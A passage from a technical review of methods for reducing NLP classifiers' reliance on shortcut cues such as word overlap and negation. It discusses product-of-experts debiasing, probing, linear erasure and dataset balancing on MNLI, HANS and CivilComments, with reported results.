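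Whether the edits help on balance depends on the encoder. BERT scored slightly higher on MNLI with the edited data than with ordinary pairs (60.2% compared with 59.7%), but RoBERTa scored lower (70.0% compared with 73.8%). *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that the edits had no advantage over a similar amount of ordinary data and could make models less robust to challenge examples. Kaushik and colleagues got more encouraging results on text from other websites, but their task was sentiment classification, where workers may have found it easier to change most of the evidence in a review.

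### Targeting several shortcuts at once

If a developer knows about several shortcuts, the obvious response is to target them together. Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2020), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, did this by training a separate bias-only model for each cue and multiplying all their predictions with the main classifier's:

$$\hat{p}(k \mid x) \propto p(k \mid x)\prod_{j=1}^{J} b_j(k \mid x)$$

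where *b*ⱼ is the bias-only model for cue *j*. They targeted cues in the hypothesis and word overlap in MNLI, first separately and then together. The "hard" pairs in the table are those that a classifier given only the hypothesis gets wrong. All figures are percentages for BERT.

| Targeted cue | Hard MNLI pairs | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6 | 61.9 |
| Hypothesis | 79.2 | 60.4 |
| Word overlap | 77.9 | 66.3 |
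| Both | 78.6 | 68.0 |

Targeting the hypothesis cue alone lowered the HANS score by 1.5 points, which is within the normal variation between runs, so it isn't good evidence that the model switched to another shortcut. Targeting both cues improved both scores and kept most of the gain from each separate method.

Liu and colleagues had less success with the same kind of product. When they combined bias-only models for overlap, the hypothesis and sentence length, accuracy was 61.5% on HANS and 70.4% on misleading hypotheses, both lower than with ordinary training. One possible reason is that the cues are correlated. A short hypothesis is more likely to contain only words from the premise, so the length and overlap models may respond to the same pairs. With two labels, if both models give one label a probability of 0.9, their product gives it 0.988. If the two models are using the same information,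 the correct probability is still 0.9, and the main classifier can lower the loss by favoring the other label.

Multiplying the weights used in reweighting was worse still, with 54.6% on HANS. This method can give little weight to a counterexample to one shortcut if it fits another. For example, a pair with complete overlap that is not entailed teaches a classifier not to rely on overlap. The overlap model might give the correct label a probability of 0.1, so the pair would get a weight of 0.9. But if the hypothesis also contains a word typical of contradictions, the hypothesis model might give the correct label a probability of 0.9, and the combined weight would be only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 before counting length.

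Liu and colleagues got their best results with the simplest approach, debiasing three classifiers separately and combining their predictions. This reached 72.5% on HANS and 73.9% on misleading hypotheses with no loss on MNLI, but it requires running three models instead of one.

All these methods assume that the list of cues is complete, or at least omits only unimportant ones. Mahabadi and colleagues state that a developer must know the possible shortcuts in advance.

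### Weak models that need no named cue

Other methods use a weak model to find the shortcuts. In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) train a copy of BERT for several passes on a small random sample of the data and use it as the bias-only model. They assume that a model needs fewer examples to learn shortcuts than to learn the task itself.

To test this, they added a number to 30% of the hypotheses in MNLI's training set. In one version, the number indicated the correct label 90% of the time. Early in training, BERT correctly classified all the test pairs whose number was correct and almost none of those whose number was wrong. A number that stands for a label is about as easy as a cue can be, so this experiment supports the assumption only for very simple shortcuts.

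The weak model worked about as well as one designed for a specific cue. Using it in a product of experts raised accuracy on HANS from 61.5% to 68.5%, compared with 67.9% with a bias-only model built for word overlap. On the PAWS paraphrase test, the F1 score for non-paraphrase pairs rose from 17.6 to 69.4, compared with 61.2 with the overlap model.

But the weak model also learned useful patterns, and the F1 score for paraphrases among ordinary Quora questions fell from 87.9 to 77.4. Utama and colleagues say that the weak model probably captures several shortcuts at once, so their method gives less weight to more of the training data. They therefore tried gradually reducing the weak model's influence during training, which raised the score for paraphrases to 80.7 but lowered the score on the PAWS non-paraphrases to 59.8. They acknowledge that the main classifier may pick up the shortcuts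 again as that influence declines.

In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Sanh and colleagues use TinyBERT as the weak model, limiting its size instead of its data. Their method assumes that a small encoder can learn the shortcuts but not much else. The method would miss a shortcut that only a larger encoder can detect, such as a subtle difference in style, and it could suppress genuine evidence that is easy to learn.

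Suppressing one shortcut can also strengthen another when the two take different amounts of training to learn. In Li and colleagues' image experiments, JTT reduced reliance on the background but increased reliance on the nearby object when its first model trained for one pass through the data. The effect reversed when that model trained for two passes.

A method that needs no named cue during training may still need one when developers choose its settings. Honda, Oka and colleagues (2024) point out in *Not Eliminate but Aggregate* that developers often make this choice using a challenge set or marked groups. They then keep the settings that work best against a known shortcut, without learning how well those settings work against other shortcuts.

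### Keeping the shortcuts and combining predictions

Honda and colleagues don't try to remove shortcuts at all. They give BERT several classification layers, called experts, and a router that decides how much weight each expert gets for a particular text:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(x)\,p^k(y \mid x)$$

Here *p*ᵏ is the prediction of expert *k* and *π*ₖ is its weight. During training, a penalty encourages the router to send different texts to different experts, so that they learn to use different cues. At test time, the developer can replace the router's weights with a more cautious way of combining the predictions.

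Suppose three experts give "entailment" probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 for a pair of sentences, and the first relies on word overlap. The router has learned that overlap is usually reliable, so it weights the first expert 0.8 and the others 0.1 each. The combined probability is 0.75. With equal weights it would be 0.4, and the classifier would reject entailment.

Honda and colleagues report that their method makes BERT more robust when a shortcut stops working, and that developers can choose its settings using only ordinary validation data. Developers can also go back to the router's weights for texts that resemble the training data. In principle, the method avoids a switch to another shortcut because it doesn't push the classifier away from any particular cue.

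The method still needs the experts to use different cues, and at least some of those cues to be reliable in the new data. The penalty makes the router treat texts differently, but it doesn't require any expert to learn the genuine cue. If one expert relies on overlap, another on negation and a third on length, even a cautious combination of their predictions is still based only on shortcuts.

### Checking a debiased model for a switch

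Researchers are still working on the problem of multiple shortcuts, and *MiMu* (2025) presents one method for transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT. Recent evidence of side effects also comes from research on social bias. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) applied four debiasing methods to ten language models and measured stereotypes about gender, profession, religion and race. Methods aimed at one category often affected the others, and most runs made the models worse at modelling language. The study doesn't directly test the argument about the training loss, because these methods changed finished models instead of fine-tuning a classifier on labelled examples.

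A developer could check whether a model has switched to another shortcut by measuring its reliance on every known cue before and after debiasing, including cues the method doesn't target. The screening step in *UNMASK* would do this with little effort by counting how often the model wrongly predicts the label that a cue suggests.

Suppose a classifier wrongly predicts "contradiction" for 20% of the non-contradictions that contain a negation and 8% of those that don't. If debiasing against word overlap raises the first figure to 30% and leaves the second at 8%, the classifier has probably come to rely more on negation. The same sentence pairs are classified before and after debiasing, so differences between the pairs can't explain the increase.

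## Why a suppressed cue stays in the model, and why some cues cannot be removed

A debiasing method can make a classifier rely less on a cue without removing the cue from the encoder's vectors. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov found that a probe could detect word overlap more easily in debiased BERT models than in ordinary ones.

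### Word overlap in debiased BERT models

Mendelson and Belinkov fine-tuned BERT on MNLI with and without debiasing. They then trained a linear probe to predict, from the summary vector, whether the premise contained every word of the hypothesis. Half the probe's examples had full overlap, so guessing would score 50%. They also measured description length and reported it as compression, the number of bits needed to send the answers without the probe divided by the number needed with it. A compression of 3.2 means 0.31 bits per answer, and 4.8 means 0.21.

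The table shows some of their models, with the classifier's own accuracy on HANS pairs whose hypothesis reuses the premise's words but is not entailed by it in the last column. The reweighting method is a variant that weights each example by (1 − *b*)^γ, where *b* is the weak model's probability for the correct label.

| BERT model | Probe accuracy (%) | Compression | Misleading HANS pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
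| Random weights | 59.7 | 1.4 | – |
| Pre-trained only | 77.4 | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 88.8 | 3.2 | 38.9 |
| Confidence regularization | 92.3 | 4.6 | 53.2 |
| Product of experts, named cues | 91.7 | 4.0 | 65.3 |
| Reweighting, TinyBERT as weak model | 93.6 | 4.8 | 75.3 |

Ordinary fine-tuning had already made overlap much easier to read, and all eight debiasing set-ups tested on MNLI made it easier still. Raising γ from 1 to 4, which strengthens the reweighting, also made overlap easier to read.

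These results don't show that the debiased models still used overlap as a shortcut. The model whose vectors gave the highest probe accuracy was also the one that overlap misled least, with 75% of the misleading pairs right instead of 39%. A probe can detect information that the classification layer ignores, so overlap can become clearer in the vector and matter less to the prediction. (It may still matter somewhat, since the model got a quarter of those pairs wrong.)

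Mendelson and Belinkov suggest, on thin evidence, that more robust models generally make the cue easier to read. They calculated seven correlations between robustness and compression, for different cues and datasets, each across only six to eight models. The correlations range from −0.26 to 0.76, and none is significant at the 5% level. On SNLI, two methods improved accuracy on HANS while making overlap slightly harder to read.

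### Cues that a classifier needs

Overlap may stay readable because a good classifier needs it. Joshi, Pan and He, in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate cues that are irrelevant to the label from cues that are needed but not enough to decide it. They use two probabilities from the study of causation:

$$\text{PN} = P(Y_{\text{cue replaced}} \neq y \mid \text{cue present},\, Y = y)$$

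$$\text{PS} = P(Y_{\text{cue added}} = y \mid \text{cue absent},\, Y \neq y)$$

The probability of necessity, PN, is the chance that a text with the cue and label *y* would lose that label if something else replaced the cue. The probability of sufficiency, PS, is the chance that adding the cue to a text with another label would change its label to *y*. Both are close to zero for an actor's name, because changing the name doesn't change the label. Negation has a high PN for contradiction but a low PS. If the premise is that a differential compounds over time and the hypothesis is "The differential will not grow", removing "not" removes the contradiction, but adding "not" to an arbitrary hypothesis often doesn't create one.

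Overlap is also a necessary cue. The premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor". Replacing "actor" with "teacher" in the hypothesis, or "paid" with "liked", removes the entailment, but replacing "the actor" with "an actor" preserves it. Most random replacements are not synonyms, so breaking the overlap usually changes the label. The value of PN depends on how one chooses the replacements, and Joshi, Pan and He mostly assign cues to the two types by judgement.

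A classifier has to combine a needed cue with other evidence. To recognise that "not good" is negative, it needs vectors that reflect the combination, and a probe can then detect "not" from them. Joshi, Pan and He tested this with a small network on number sequences like those of Lovering and colleagues, again with the number 2 as the cue. In one task, the label depended only on whether the first two numbers were equal, so the 2 was irrelevant. In the other, the presence of a 2 reversed the label. As they gradually weakened the correlation between the 2 and the label in the training data, the 2 became harder to detect in the first task but stayed easy to detect in the second, even when it had no correlation with the label.

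They then compared overlap in MNLI with an irrelevant cue. For this cue, they added a pair of exclamation marks to hypotheses so that the marks indicated "neutral" 90% of the time. The table gives the compression for probes on the larger RoBERTa. Subsampling means deleting training examples until the cue no longer predicts the label.

| Training method | Word overlap | Exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|
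| Ordinary | 3.5 | 47.6 |
| Subsampling | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| Product of experts | 4.2 | 42.9 |
| Reweighting | 3.9 | 48.5 |

Subsampling made the exclamation marks much harder to read from the model and left overlap as easy to read as before, as the distinction predicts. But reweighting and the product of experts hardly changed how readable the exclamation marks were, so even an irrelevant cue can stay readable after debiasing. Subsampling may differ because it removes the correlation from the training examples, while the other two methods change only how much each example counts.

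The model's need for the cue explains why overlap stays readable, but doesn't fully explain why debiasing makes it more readable. Mendelson and Belinkov probed for nine general properties of sentences, such as tense and whether the subject was plural, and found that debiasing made little difference. This is evidence against the explanation that the debiased models had become better at grammar, which involves matching the words of the two sentences.

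Another possibility is that debiasing teaches the classifier to treat overlap as evidence against entailment, which also requires detecting overlap. Clark and colleagues' product of experts had this effect with a planted token. A classifier that reversed the overlap cue would start rejecting HANS pairs that are entailed. In the *UNMASK* experiments, every debiased model except those treated with linear erasure still got more than 97% of the entailed pairs right, which makes a strong reversal unlikely.

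Irrelevant and needed cues also require different tests. With an irrelevant cue, such as an actor's name, a researcher can swap in another name and check that the prediction stays the same. Changing a needed cue should change the prediction, so the researcher has to keep the cue and change the rest of the text, which can introduce new difficulties. In Joshi, Pan and He's tests, BERT correctly classified only 13% of non-entailed HANS pairs, but 82.5% of non-entailed MNLI pairs in which the premise contained over 80% of the hypothesis's words. The larger RoBERTa scored 56% and 94%. HANS contains constructions that are rare in MNLI, so some errors that look like reliance on overlap may come from unfamiliar grammar.

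### When the last layer is at fault

If ordinary fine-tuning already teaches BERT the genuine features, a developer may only need to change how much weight the last layer gives them. This is the reasoning behind last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko and colleagues introduced. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used it in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* to compare the features that different training methods produce. They trained encoders in several ways, then gave each one a new last layer trained on balanced groups. If Group DRO produced better features than ordinary training, it should still perform better after both models get a new last layer.

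The table gives BERT's worst-group accuracy in percent. The MNLI groups combine label and negation. The CivilComments groups combine toxicity with whether the comment mentions any of the eight identities, so there are four groups instead of the usual 16.

| Training | MNLI, original layer | MNLI, new layer | CivilComments, original layer | CivilComments, new layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.5 | 72.6 | 61.0 | 78.8 |
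| Group DRO, stopped early | 73.5 | 73.3 | 80.4 | 77.3 |

Group DRO led by 6 points on MNLI and 19 on CivilComments, but its lead nearly disappeared on MNLI and became a small deficit on CivilComments. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Group DRO works mainly by improving the last layer.

Fine-tuning produced most of the useful features. With a new last layer, a BERT that had never been fine-tuned reached 37.4% worst-group accuracy on MNLI, compared with 73.8% for one that had been fine-tuned in the ordinary way. When the new layer was trained to predict whether the hypothesis contained a negation, the figure rose from 69.9% without fine-tuning to 83.6% with it. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore made both the genuine evidence and the cue easier to read from the model's features.

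Part of the CivilComments gain may again come simply from labeling more comments toxic. Izmailov and colleagues also trained a model with the toxic and harmless classes weighted equally, but without balancing the identities. With its original last layer, this model had a worst-group accuracy of 78.9%, as good as the ordinary model with a new last layer. They did use identity labels to decide when to stop training, and without them the model reached only 63.4%. Still, the whole gain was possible without balancing the identities, so it is weak evidence that the new layer corrected the weight on identity terms.

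On MNLI, even with a new last layer, the model's accuracy on its worst group was about ten points below its average. A better encoder helped more than a new last layer did. The larger DeBERTa scored 81.2% on its worst group with its original last layer and 84.8% with a new one.

These tests concern negation, which a few words can signal. A new last layer can't recover word order if the summary vector doesn't represent it, and it didn't help BERT on HANS in *UNMASK*. In that study, the new layer made BERT respond 62% less to edits that removed the known cues, but BERT's worst-group accuracy on MNLI fell sharply. A classifier can respond less to a cue because it has become less confident in all its predictions, so a weaker response doesn't prove that it uses better evidence.

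### Erasing the cue from the vectors

If changing the weights isn't enough, a developer might try to delete the cue from the model's vectors. The method behind amnesic probing trains a linear probe to detect the cue, removes the direction the probe uses, and repeats until no probe succeeds. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can go wrong even when the vectors represent the cue perfectly, because the probe may also use task features.

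A vector with two components shows how. The task component *m* is 1 or −1 and gives the correct label. The cue component *c* is positive if the cue is present and negative if it is absent. *m* and *c* have the same sign in 80% of texts, where *c* has size 1, and opposite signs in the remaining 20%, where *c* has size 2.

A probe that used only *c* would be right every time, with a smallest margin of 1. A probe that gave *m* half as much weight as *c* would also be right every time, and its smallest margin would be 3/√5, or about 1.34. Training that favours large margins therefore chooses the second probe. Removing its direction changes the task component to

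$$m' = 0.8\,m - 0.4\,c$$

Before the removal, a classifier that used only *m* was unaffected by the cue. Afterwards, two texts with *m* = 1 get scores of 0.4 and 1.6, depending on the cue. A new probe can still identify the cue in 80% of texts because the remaining component is correlated with it. The program would therefore remove the only direction left, and with it all information about the task.

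Kumar and colleagues saw both problems in real encoders. They simplified MNLI to contradiction or no contradiction and trained RoBERTa on pairs that either all contained a negation or all lacked one, so negation could not help predict the label. Erasing negation should then have made no difference, but repeated erasure reduced the classifier to guessing whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the erasure. In a task with artificial text, stopping the erasure when accuracy first dropped left a classifier that relied on the cue more than before. Adversarial removal, which trains the encoder to make a probe fail, had similar problems. On MNLI, it made a classifier that had not used negation start to use it.

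Most of these experiments kept the original classification layer, and retraining it after each removal could repair some of the damage. Removal harmed classifiers that had not relied on the cue, which also weakens amnesic probing as a test of whether a classifier uses a cue.

LEACE, the exact form of linear erasure, doesn't depend on a trained probe, but a correlation between cue and label is still a problem. In the example, *m* averages 0.6 when the cue is present and −0.6 when it is absent. LEACE has to make these averages equal, so it has to change *m*.

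In *UNMASK*, applying LEACE to BERT lowered accuracy on SNLI from 80% to 63%, alongside the 15-point loss on MNLI. BERT got more of the misleading HANS pairs right, and its accuracy on those that merely reuse the premise's words rose from 10% to 50%. But its accuracy on the entailed HANS pairs fell from about 99% to under 75%, because removing overlap took away a cue that had supported correct predictions of entailment as well as wrong ones.

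The implementation may have caused part of this loss, but the pattern across tasks fits the distinction between the two types of cue. LEACE helped on CivilComments, where most of the erased cues were identity terms, and hurt on film reviews, where they were opinion words. The film-review model also lost 11 points on Yelp reviews and 16 on tweets. RoBERTa's results fit less well, because it lost only two points on SNLI even though the erased cues again included overlap.

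Joshi, Pan and He's comparison is cleaner because they first balanced the training data to make the cue and the label independent. They then erased overlap from the larger RoBERTa by repeated projection. After about 300 rounds, probes could no longer detect overlap well, and accuracy on non-entailed pairs with high overlap fell sharply at the same point. Erasing the exclamation-mark cue did little harm. Correlation with the label can't explain this difference, but removing 300 directions may have erased other information along with overlap.

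Eisenstein's restaurant example, in which the negation and the adjective predict the label only in combination, shows why a better erasure method cannot avoid such a loss. If a program perfectly erased the negation and nothing else, the classifier would be left with "delicious" or "disappointing", and the label is positive half the time for each word.

### Balancing the data cue by cue

A developer could instead leave the encoder alone and remove the correlations from the training data. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that this can't finish the job. They start from Gardner and colleagues' standard, under which every word should be equally common with each label, and give a tiny training set that meets it:

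| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| "very good" | Positive |
| "very bad" | Negative |
| "not good" | Negative |
| "not bad" | Positive |

Each word appears once with each label, but a classifier can still memorise the four pairs of words. It may then label "not very good" as positive because the text contains "very good". If the pairs were balanced too, the classifier could still memorise combinations of three words, and then longer ones. If every combination up to the length of the longest text were balanced, nothing in the dataset would predict the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing would remove every spurious correlation and still leave enough to learn from.

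This argument is weaker when it is extended to complete texts. To balance a complete text, a dataset would have to contain it equally often with both labels. Removing a shortcut doesn't require that, since a complete text normally determines its own label. The argument also assumes that nobody can add longer texts. In one of the paper's examples, the label is 1 if exactly one of two features is present. The paper balances the pairs of features by adding a copy of each example with an extra symbol and the opposite label, and says that this would prevent a model from learning. But the two features and the symbol together still determine the label, although this longer combination is harder to learn.

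The argument also assumes that every correlation between words and labels is a fault, an assumption Eisenstein rejects. If only irrelevant cues need balancing, a developer can make an actor's name equally common in positive and negative reviews without losing any of the critics' opinions. In principle, the developer can stop once the irrelevant cues are balanced.

Much of the argument still holds in practice. SNLI's 28,000 different words form about 392 million possible pairs, but the dataset has only 570,152 examples, so most pairs are too rare to measure, let alone balance. Adding examples also creates new cues. If someone adds "not very good" as a negative text to the training set above, the classifier can fit it by learning that "not very" is negative, and will then get "not very bad" wrong.

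Joshi, Pan and He showed a further limit of balancing for needed cues. They selected one set of MNLI pairs with high overlap and another with low overlap, balanced the labels within each, and trained the larger RoBERTa on one set at a time. A model trained on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments, even though overlap had not predicted the label in its training data. When they did the same with the exclamation marks, the model performed similarly on both sets.

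The likely reason is that the two kinds of pair require different knowledge. A high-overlap pair may require only the knowledge that "the whole week" and "the entire week" mean the same. A low-overlap pair may require the knowledge that someone who lives in northern Canada lives in a cold place. Balancing removes the benefit of relying on overlap alone, but it doesn't supply examples of what the model should learn instead.

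Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that complete balancing would be undesirable, because people rely on defaults when a text leaves something out. For example, someone who receives a present is usually pleased, and a model that had never learned this would be worse at understanding stories. They make an exception for social biases, which they think developers should try to remove. Their objection to balancing is therefore less relevant to a toxicity classifier, which needs no default assumption about comments that mention Muslims.

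They recommend training on more texts with negation, sarcasm and metaphor, and letting models decline to answer. They gave a RoBERTa sentiment classifier the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which doesn't reveal whether the writer liked the film. The classifier labeled it positive with 99.99% confidence, and three methods for measuring word importance all ranked "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential words. With only two labels, the classifier could indicate ambiguity only through low confidence. A rule that made it abstain at low confidence would not have caught this error.
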